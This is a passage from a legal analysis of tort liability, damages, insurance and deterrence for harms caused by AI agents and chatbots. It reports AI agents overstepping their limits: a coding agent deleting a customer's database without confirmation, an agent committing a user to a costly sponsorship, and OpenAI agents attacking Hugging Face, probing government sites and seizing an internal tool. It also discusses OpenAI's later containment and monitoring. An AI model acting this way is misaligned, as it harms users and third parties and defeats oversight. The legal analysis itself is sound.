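Some scholars would apply the rule to AI agents by analogy. In the earlier example of the agent that tidies online storage, the company owed nothing for the stranger's deleted database because it had taken reasonable care. But if a human employee had deleted it without checking whose it was, a court would probably find the employee careless and make the company pay. The company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the employee with software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that treating software and employees alike would remove this advantage and might discourage some AI-driven layoffs.

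It is unclear, though, which company should count as the employer. PocketOS assigned the work, Cursor set the rules and Anthropic trained the model. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts often look at which firm controlled the particular job. For an AI agent, that firm could be a small business that cannot change the software.

Courts would also need a standard of care for the software. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in the time a person would make ten, but no careful person would make that one. If courts compared each mistake with human conduct, the company would be liable for that mistake and get no credit for the nine the agent avoided. Mukherjee and Chang add that vicarious liability rests on control, which an agent's independence weakens. That objection seems less serious, because employers are already liable for pilots and surgeons whose decisions they cannot direct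 moment by moment.

A court can often hold a company responsible without the analogy, as the Canadian tribunal did in the case of Air Canada's chatbot. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has taken a similar view. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned AI companies that human operators, not their tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI.

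Ferguson's view does not bind courts in tort cases or determine which of several companies is responsible. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. Zweifel-Keegan also recalls that two years earlier Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson objected to penalising the developer of a general-purpose tool for misuse that others might commit. The two positions are compatible if a company is responsible for the agents it runs but not for everything customers do with the tools it sells.

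### Comparative fault and joint and several liability

Suppose the customer in a case like PocketOS's proves a loss of $1 million at trial, and the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the customer, 40% to the tool maker, 20% to the cloud provider and 10% to the model developer. Under comparative fault, which most states use in some form, the judge would deduct the customer's 30% and award $700,000.

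Under several liability, each defendant pays only for its own share, so the tool maker owes $400,000, the cloud provider $200,000 and the model developer $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $700,000 from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover the others' shares. The choice of rule matters most when a defendant cannot pay:

| Rule | Customer collects if all can pay | Customer collects if the tool maker has no money |
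|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Contributory negligence, under which any fault by the customer bars the claim | $0 | $0 |

Under joint and several liability, the two solvent companies would usually divide the tool maker's share in proportion to their own fault. The cloud provider would end up paying about $467,000 and the model developer about $233,000. A wealthy model developer therefore has reason to worry about its customers' finances even if a jury is likely to assign it only a small share of the fault.

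States differ widely in how they divide liability. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses but not to non-economic losses such as emotional distress. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases over automated decisions.

Vicarious liability can also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If courts assigned an agent's conduct to its deployer in the same way, some victims could collect much more.

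Jurors may blame the software itself, even though they cannot assign it fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to divide fault in invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to speed up a website, and the agent deleted data belonging to a neighbour who shared the server. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked for a new division.

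In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user instead of assigning all of it to the company behind the system. Many participants roughly scaled up everyone's share, but in 26 answers the victim or user received more than this scaling would explain. The participants did not hear lawyers or deliberate as a jury, so the exact figures may not carry over to real trials. Still, California's section 1714.46 can stop a company from blaming its AI without stopping jurors from doing so. In the example above, moving ten percentage points from the tool maker to the customer would cut the award by $100,000.

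Blame can also fall on the person closest to the machine. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone".

### What contracts change

A jury might never assign percentages of fault in a dispute between PocketOS and its suppliers. PocketOS lost data and money but suffered no physical injury, so the economic loss rule would probably limit it to whatever rights its contracts gave it.

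Software contracts commonly cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year and exclude lost profits. A customer that pays $100 a month could then recover at most $1,200 of a $1 million loss. Courts generally enforce such caps between businesses, but in 2025 California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability. Suppose an injured person wins $500,000 from a tool maker whose customer had promised to indemnify it for harm resulting from the customer's instructions. The injured person still collects from the tool maker, which can then demand the money from the customer. Nguyen and colleagues observe that developers and deployers are usually both corporations and can negotiate such terms in advance. A startup that accepts a large supplier's standard form has much less choice, and an indemnity from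 a company without money is worth little.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker. The proceedings are often confidential and do not create binding precedent, so other companies learn little from them about what reasonable care requires. Many clauses also ban class actions, which makes small claims harder to bring.

These terms normally don't bind strangers. Suppose the deletion had erased a warning about a rental car's brakes, and the car had then hit a cyclist. She never accepted Cursor's or Railway's terms, so if she could prove their carelessness contributed to the crash, she could seek full damages. The rental firms had no reason to accept those terms either, but they lost only money. The economic loss rule would probably defeat their negligence claims, so they would have to rely on their own contracts with PocketOS.

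A person harmed by an AI product may have accepted the company's terms even if they seem to have no relationship with the company. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for defamation, alleging that its Bing search engine had confused him with a convicted terrorist of a similar name. Microsoft invoked the arbitration clause in its user agreement, and in October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland paused the case for arbitration. Companies with hundreds of millions of users can make the same argument against many of the people their products harm.

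### The interaction-based framework

Two academic proposals would give courts a more systematic way to trace responsibility. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would have them examine the step that caused the harm. If a person controlled each action, the AI was a tool, and ordinary product rules apply. If a person set the goal and the agent chose how to reach it, or the agent gave advice that the person carried out, the two were collaborating. If the agent pursued a goal nobody had given it, Yao calls this "autonomous drift".

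A court would use the agent's log to answer four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without confirmation?

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal but not the method. Such a client is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Yao would place liability on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without approval.

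For autonomous drift, Yao relies on the old "frolic" rule, under which an employer is not liable if a delivery driver abandons the route for a purely personal trip and hits someone. Yao would likewise not hold the user liable for the drifting agent, but would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

PocketOS's case looks like collaboration with an unauthorised method. The company set a routine goal, and the agent deleted the volume while trying to solve a problem it ran into. The deletion was high-risk and nobody confirmed it. Yao's approach would therefore mainly hold Cursor responsible, and possibly Railway, which provided the service the agent used. PocketOS would still share responsibility if it had knowingly given the agent broad powers.

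The comparison with contractors explains why a user might escape liability, but not why the developer should pay. A careless human contractor pays for the harm, but software has no money, so Yao needs a separate claim against the developer for negligence or defective design. If a business has lost only data and revenue, that claim is again subject to the economic loss rule.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers should build in confirmation before high-risk acts, clear signs of uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A judge can check whether these features exist without understanding how the model works. But Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving every prompt. The company most likely to be sued may also control the log, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept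 poor records.

### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang would treat an AI system's features as evidence about the people behind it. The goal a developer built into the system would be evidence of intent, the system's ability to predict consequences evidence of foresight, and its safeguards evidence of care. A court would then draw a graph connecting the people, organisations and AI systems involved, and use it to trace fault to developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners, who train an existing model further.

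Nothing in the public account suggests that anyone designed the Cursor agent to destroy customer data, so the agent's goal would not show intent. If its training had rewarded finishing tasks regardless of damage, that could be evidence of carelessness. If the agent had logged that the deletion might be permanent, the log would help show that the harm was foreseeable. The lack of a confirmation step would count against both Cursor and Railway.

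Mukherjee and Chang go too far in proposing to treat developers as knowing the risks described in their training data. Large models train on text about nearly every known danger, so almost any accident would be foreseeable. Warnings that appeared during testing are much better evidence of foresight, because staff could have acted on them before releasing the system. A prediction the model makes seconds before an accident is weaker evidence, unless the company could have built software to stop the action automatically.

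Neither framework binds a court. For PocketOS, both point to the missing approval step, as would an ordinary negligence analysis. The graph could be more useful when hundreds of agents from different companies interact and no single log covers the whole event.

### Open-weight models

Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls or has access to, so it can update the model or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer usually cannot monitor those copies or take them back.

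Releasing a model's weights openly shifts much of the responsibility to the people who modify and deploy the model. Suppose someone retrains an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The original developer could argue that the modification and the crime broke the chain of causation. That argument is weaker if the developer knew that people could easily remove the safeguards, because the misuse was then foreseeable. The developer would mostly have to exercise reasonable care before release, since it cannot fix every copy afterwards.

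Strict products liability may also not apply, because it generally covers only commercial sellers. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers looks more like a commercial seller than a university that publishes one for research. A disclaimer in the model's licence may limit claims by people who accept it, but it does not bind the hospital.

In California, the person who retrained the model could not use its autonomy as a defense either, because section 1714.46 also covers people who modify an AI system. But that person may be anonymous or have no money. The hospital would then have a strong incentive to sue the original developer, even though it had the least control over the final system.

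### Delaware's plan for AI-run companies

Delaware is considering a legal form for businesses that AI agents manage. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all within a supervised trial (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). On 26 October, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

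Under the plan, a victim could sue the company the agent manages. This differs from making the software itself a legal person, which Idaho and Utah have forbidden by statute. Supporters of legal personhood for AI argue that it could fill gaps in accountability, especially if the new entity had to carry insurance. Critics cited by Mukherjee and Chang warn that personhood could shield the people who create and deploy the system from liability.

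The critics' concern applies to AI-run companies (AICs) if they can operate with very little money. Suppose a car rental firm hires an AIC to manage its database, and the AIC deletes other businesses' records. The AIC would be an independent contractor, so the rental firm would generally not be liable for its carelessness. If the AIC had $10,000 and owed $1 million, the victims would have to find a careless owner or developer behind it to collect the rest, or persuade a court to disregard its separate legal status. The rental firm could thus face less liability than if it had given the job to an employee.

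## What a successful claim pays, and who can pay it

A victim who establishes that the right company is liable still has to prove how much it owes and collect the money. The amount depends heavily on which kinds of damages the law allows.

### Compensatory, statutory and punitive damages

Compensatory damages cover the victim's losses, including bills, missed income, distress and damage to reputation. The singer Tom Waits won $375,000 in compensatory damages from Frito-Lay, which had used an imitator of his voice in a radio advertisement. The jury awarded $100,000 for the value of his services, $200,000 for his distress and $75,000 for harm to his professional standing. An unknown voice actor would probably get much less, because their licence fee and reputation are worth less.

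Statutory damages are amounts that a legislature sets in advance, so the victim doesn't have to prove the size of the loss. California, for example, sets a $750 minimum for an unauthorised use of someone's voice.

Punitive damages punish the defendant and discourage others. Waits received $2 million in punitive damages, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards in 1992. Diamond (1997) points out in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard* that punitive damages are for outrageous behaviour and that negligence alone does not justify them. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, someone senior must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Hugging Face would therefore need evidence that senior people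 at OpenAI knew the tests endangered outsiders and went ahead anyway.

| Harm | Compensatory | Statutory | Punitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | Licence fee, lost work, distress | At least $750 in California | In New York, if the use was knowing |
| False statement | Lost business, reputation, distress | Usually none | Only with actual malice, on matters of public concern |
| Scam | The money lost | At least $500 per illegal robocall | Against the scammer, but not a merely careless company |
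| Intrusion | Investigation, repairs, sometimes lost income | None under the federal hacking law | Under California's hacking law, if wilful and malicious |

Some injuries are real but hard to value in money. A court opinion in CALI's casebook chapter *Punitive Damages* gives the example of spitting on someone in anger. According to the opinion, a generous punitive award is safe in such a case because spitting has no social value, so the award won't accidentally discourage anything useful. The same reasoning fits a sexual deepfake made to humiliate someone, but it fits a chatbot's mistake about a builder much less well, because a generous award could also discourage the chatbot's many useful answers.

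Even a full award rarely compensates the victim fully, because in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, and an injured plaintiff's lawyers often take about a third of the recovery. Some statutes, including California's publicity and hacking statutes, make an exception and let a winning plaintiff recover legal fees.

### Small losses and class actions

Suppose an AI agent installs a faulty update that ruins a $150 thermostat in each of 20,000 homes. The total damage is $3 million, but nobody will pay a lawyer $5,000 to recover $150. A lawyer who brings a class action for all 20,000 owners and expects a quarter of the recovery could earn $750,000.

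A federal judge will allow a class action for damages only if the questions the members share outweigh those specific to each member. The thermostat owners would probably qualify, because the same update broke every device. Scam victims would find it harder, because each heard a different call and had their own reasons for believing it. People defamed by a chatbot face a similar problem, since each false answer is about a different person.

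The Supreme Court made such cases harder in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages in federal court. People suing as a class because a chatbot had stored or could generate falsehoods about them would face the same obstacle, unless they could show that someone else had read the falsehoods.

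Class actions are most powerful when combined with statutory damages. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work for about 480,000 works, to settle a copyright class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work when infringement is wilful, so Anthropic could in theory have owed as much as $72 billion. Catalogues of the pirate libraries also made it fairly easy to identify the books. Victims of a defective chatbot can seldom claim statutory damages, and there is seldom a comparable list to identify them.

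Many people never collect their share of a settlement. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the median claims rate was 9% in the consumer settlements it studied. Low claims rates weaken deterrence only if unclaimed money goes back to the company. Arbitration clauses that ban class actions are a larger obstacle to deterrence.

### Logs and access to the model

Victims can recover only for harm they can prove, and the company often holds the best evidence. Because a chatbot's answers vary, a plaintiff who repeats a prompt months later may get a harmless reply. She needs the original conversation, the version of the model that produced it, and any hidden instructions the deployer added. If an agent caused the harm, she also needs the record of its commands and permissions.

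Courts can order companies to hand over such records. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news publishers suing it over copyright. The publishers could afford experts to search the conversations, but most individuals could not.

Experts with access to the model can run experiments. Suppose they rerun an agent's task 1,000 times on the version that caused the damage, and the agent deletes a stranger's files in 30 of the runs. The developer will have trouble arguing that the danger was too rare to discover in testing. If the experts then add a confirmation step and the deletions stop, they also have good evidence that the missing step caused the loss. They can't run these experiments if the developer has discarded that version.

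A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records after that, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the records would have hurt the company's case, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes logs after 30 days, before anyone complains, usually doesn't violate this duty. Routine deletion protects users' privacy, but a victim who discovers the harm after two months may have no evidence to show a court.

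### Why a company may skip a worthwhile precaution

Suppose, hypothetically, that a $40,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $10 million harm by one percentage point. It would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the company compares the cost with its expected liability, which is what it can expect to pay given the chance that nobody makes it pay.

If victims trace half of such harms to the company, half of those lead to suits, and the victims win and collect in 80% of the suits, the company pays for only

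0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

of the harm it causes. The precaution therefore saves the company $20,000 in expected liability, and the company skips it. It would buy the precaution only if it expected to pay for at least 40% of such harms.

No step in this calculation looks like a serious failure of the courts. Half the harms are traceable and most victims who sue win, yet only 20% of the incentive remains. For voice-clone scams the figure is probably far lower, since no US court appears to have made a cloning company pay a scam victim. Legal fees and bad publicity add to the incentive, because a company may bear both even if it wins.

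### Multiplying the damages

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, propose that courts make up for the harms that escape liability by awarding more for those that don't. The total award should equal the harm divided by the enforcement rate, the share of such harms the company pays for. At a rate of 0.2, the award is five times the harm, so a court that finds the company liable would award $50 million, with $10 million in compensation and $40 million in punitive damages. The precaution now saves 1% × 0.2 × $50 million, or $100,000, so the company buys it.

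American courts decide punitive damages differently. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a careless company that was likely to escape liability would owe them even if its conduct was not outrageous, and an outrageous company that was certain to be caught would ordinarily owe none. Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for malicious acts that bring the wrongdoer an illicit gain.

The Constitution also limits the size of the award. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that when the compensation is already large, punitive damages equal to it may be the limit. The $40 million award is four times the compensation, so a court might well reduce it. If victims collected for only one scam in twenty, the formula would require punitive damages of nineteen times the loss. Calandrillo (2012) argues that this ceiling makes no economic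 sense and that the Court should abolish it. But Sharkey (2013) writes in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the Court has all but rejected economic deterrence as a basis for punitive damages and emphasises retribution instead. She notes that states keep some freedom to pursue deterrence.

Juries may also struggle with the formula. In Viscusi's *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, 353 jury-eligible people applied numerical instructions to several cases, and few arrived at the right amount. Many abandoned the formula when a plaintiff's lawyer suggested a figure or they heard of similar awards in the media. Real jurors would have a harder task, because nobody knows how many harms by AI systems go undetected.

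The correct multiplier also varies from case to case. A developer that publicly admits its agents attacked someone has removed the difficulty of tracing those agents, so it should face a lower multiplier than a developer that hides an attack. Varying the multiplier this way would reward companies for coming forward, while a flat multiplier of five would make those companies pay too much.

Polinsky and Shavell themselves doubt that punitive damages punish the right people when the defendant is a company, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost while the employees responsible may lose nothing.

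### The judgment-proof problem

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court, from the judgment-proof defendant, who cannot pay the award. Higher damages can make up for the chance that a defendant disappears, but they add no deterrence if a lower award would already take everything the defendant has.

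Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. In the economic model described earlier, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company whose assets y are smaller than the harm h minimises roughly x + p(x)y, so it spends too little on care.

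Suppose a startup has $2 million and victims always sue and win. If the $40,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $10 million harm by one percentage point, it saves the startup at most 1% of $2 million, or $20,000, so the startup skips it. Raising the award to $50 million wouldn't change that decision, because the startup still can't lose more than $2 million.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the precaution cuts the startup's chance of causing the harm from 3% to 2%:

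| | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $60,000 expected liability | $40,000 + $40,000 expected liability = $80,000 |
| Negligence | $60,000 expected liability | $40,000 and no liability |

Under negligence the startup buys the precaution, because reasonable care frees it from all liability. This advantage shrinks if the court can tell which accidents the precaution would have prevented. The careless startup would then owe damages only for those accidents, so its expected liability would fall to $20,000 and it would skip the precaution again.

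A company that cannot pay will also take on too many dangerous activities. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it stands to lose only its $100 million. Owners can deliberately create a similar situation by putting a risky business into a separate company with little money. Courts sometimes hold the owners liable anyway, but not merely because the company turned out to have too little money.

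Lovo's bankruptcy filing, with assets of about $245,000, shows how soon a small developer can reach this point. The largest developers can pay for almost any ordinary injury. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. But the same analysis puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so victims of a disaster might have to share the company's remaining assets with its suppliers.

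Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* that a catastrophe, such as the failure of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. If the harm were $500 billion and Anthropic could pay $131 billion, it would bear about a quarter of the loss. If the harm killed most of humanity, the developer's ability to pay would hardly matter, because there might be no court to award damages.

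### How insurers have treated AI

Liability insurance can pay victims when the company cannot. Many businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. It normally also pays for the business's lawyer. Until recently, these policies rarely mentioned AI, so whether they covered a claim involving AI depended on their general wording.

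In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the broadest removes all three kinds of cover for harm arising from generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes ISO's definition of generative AI, which is a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. Most of today's AI agents would fit that definition. A shop whose chatbot libels a competitor could therefore find that its liability policy no longer covers the claim.

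ISO proposed a separate exclusion for punitive damages in the same set of forms, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). California and New York already bar companies from insuring against punitive damages for their own misconduct. Without insurance, the company must pay these damages itself, which preserves the deterrent if it has the money.

Some insurers have gone further. Jones Day (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer Berkley, but adds that cyber or property insurance may still cover some business interruptions. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

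But AI exclusions are far from universal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. This can help the customer, because courts usually read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, but the customer may have to sue to find out whether the policy pays. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quoted John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could also create "real confusion and uncertainty".

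A few companies sell specialist AI cover. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for claims when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. But Erin Kenneally says most companies have not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company sells data to insurers that want to price AI risks, so she has an interest in the market growing.

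The largest risks may be uninsurable. In its share registration, made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that a single insurer or even the whole industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company kept the warning in its amended registration of 10 November, which Platkin LLP quotes in the nonprofits' complaint. The warning is plausible, although companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in such documents, since investors can sue over omissions. Insurers can pay for house fires because few of their customers' houses burn down on the same day, whereas a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once.

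Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. According to the filing, Anthropic has also agreed to some indemnities with no upper limit, so it could owe a very large sum over a claim against somebody else.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance makes a company more careful if the insurer can see the company's precautions and adjusts the premium to match. Suppose the startup with $2 million buys full cover for the $10 million harm under strict liability. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium is $300,000 when the chance of the harm is 3%, and $200,000 when it is 2%. The startup will now spend $40,000 on the precaution, which it would not have done uninsured, because the precaution cuts its premium by $100,000.

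If the insurer cannot check whether the startup is careful, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the startup saves nothing by taking care. Without insurance, the startup would have bought an equally effective precaution that cost less than $20,000 to protect its own money, so insurance would make it less careful. Insurers can reduce this effect by making the customer pay part of each loss.

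An insurer can easily verify some AI precautions, such as a consent check in voice-cloning software, an isolated test network or a required approval before an agent deletes data. Other precautions are hard to observe, and Shavell gives the example of how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. A developer's decision to resume testing after agents have escaped is also hard to observe, because an insurer that reviews the developer once a year would probably learn of it too late.

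Companies with few assets have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. Four-fifths of the startup's premium, for example, would pay for losses that it could not have paid itself. Governments can require insurance, as most US states do for drivers. But *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

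The new exclusions will therefore give a developer with billions of dollars more reason to be careful, because it must pay its own claims. They will add much less incentive for a small deployer with almost no assets, and the people it injures will lose the insurer that might have paid them.

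## Whether the threat of lawsuits changes what AI companies do

AI companies have added many precautions since people began suing them, but the lawsuits did not necessarily cause these changes. A convincing example of deterrence must meet three conditions: the company acted after it had reason to fear liability, other pressures don't explain the change equally well, and the change reduces harm. Dates alone rarely establish the first, because a company can fear a lawsuit long before anyone files one. The second is the hardest to establish, because the events that lead to lawsuits also bring bad press, lost customers and letters from officials. Establishing the third requires measuring injuries, or at least how the model behaves, rather than just listing new features.

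### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI tightened its restrictions on teenagers as lawsuits against it increased. When Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over her son's death, the company announced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In December, within days of a suit by two Texas families, it announced a separate model for under-18s. More families sued in September 2025, and on 29 October the company said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November.

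This sequence passes the first test. The final step is the most telling, because closing the main feature to a whole group of users is expensive, while a pop-up costs almost nothing. But by then the FTC had demanded information from the company, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and, one day earlier, senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Character.AI gave news reports and regulators' questions as its reasons. That explanation deserves limited weight, because a company being sued would be unlikely to name the lawsuits, but regulators were in fact putting pressure on it.

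Nobody appears to have published data on whether teenagers came to less harm. Some will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

### OpenAI's changes after the Raine suit

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September. In October the company reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. These results are better evidence of change than the parental controls because they measure what the model writes, but they don't measure whether fewer users were harmed.

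However, OpenAI had been moving in this direction before the suit. By its own figures, the first version of GPT-5, released on 7 August, already gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than the older GPT-4o. In September the FTC opened an inquiry, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. OpenAI needed the attorneys general's cooperation to restructure, so their letter may have worried it more than a lawsuit that would take years. The suit probably sped up the announcements, but it is much less clear that it caused the improvement in the model.

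### Corrections of false statements

Someone who sues over a false statement wants a narrow change, so it should be easier to see whether the lawsuit caused it. Robby Starbuck complained to Meta in August 2024 about accusations its chatbot had made against him, and Meta tried to stop the chatbot from discussing him. He alleged that the accusations continued in a voice feature. When he sued in April 2025, a senior Meta executive publicly apologised and admitted that the earlier fix had not solved the underlying problem. The lawsuit got the attention of senior people, which the complaint had not done, and Meta settled in August 2025.

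Google gives less reason for optimism. Starbuck and James Keene both allege that its AI produced more falsehoods about them after they had complained.

ChatGPT's blocks on particular names also fit several explanations. One blocked name was that of Brian Hood, who had threatened to sue. Another was that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor who had written in the press about a false accusation generated by ChatGPT but had not sued. A third was that of an Italian data protection official, who said he had used his rights under European privacy law. A threat to sue was therefore apparently not necessary to get a name blocked. Blocking is also a crude remedy, because it doesn't make the model more accurate about anyone else.

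### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was far more expensive than a name filter. The dates show how much of it came before anyone sued over the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Legal and political events |
|---|---|---|
| July | Halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks | |
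| 16 September | Disclosed six more incidents | |
| 20 September | Began a second pause | |
| 28 September | Delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further for now |
| 29 September | | First known suit over the attack; AI executives due at the White House |
| 1 October | Ended the second pause | California revealed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI |
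| 16 November | Announced assessments by four outside organisations | California sued |

The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for achieving goals. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives two reasons for the slowdown, the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The company will not pass that cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

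Fear of liability could explain part of this. OpenAI already faced a dozen coordinated suits over ChatGPT, and its lawyers must have realised in July that Hugging Face could bring another. Isolation and monitoring are also the precautions a court would expect under the Hand formula. But damages for this one attack would probably cover mostly investigators' wages and repairs, which is little compared with the cost of delaying the training of a leading company's best models. If fear of liability was the reason, OpenAI was more likely worried about liability for a larger attack in future.

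Reputation explains at least as much as the threat of lawsuits does, because OpenAI sells its models to businesses that must trust those models with their systems. The two explanations overlap, because lawsuits can also damage a company's reputation. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites research finding that this reputational harm deters companies more than the damages do. In this case, though, the publicity came before any lawsuit.

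Government pressure was also growing. The second pause became public on 25 or 26 September, hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. But President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", and at that point the pressure came more from members of Congress and the states than from the White House. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described California's investigation as part of a wider inquiry into the dangers of OpenAI's models.

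OpenAI also had a motive to improve containment to protect itself as well as strangers, because its agents had seized control of one of its own internal tools.

A comparison with Anthropic counts slightly against liability as the main explanation. Anthropic is subject to the same tort law, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a notorious attack to answer for. This is only one comparison, and Anthropic's models may have behaved differently.

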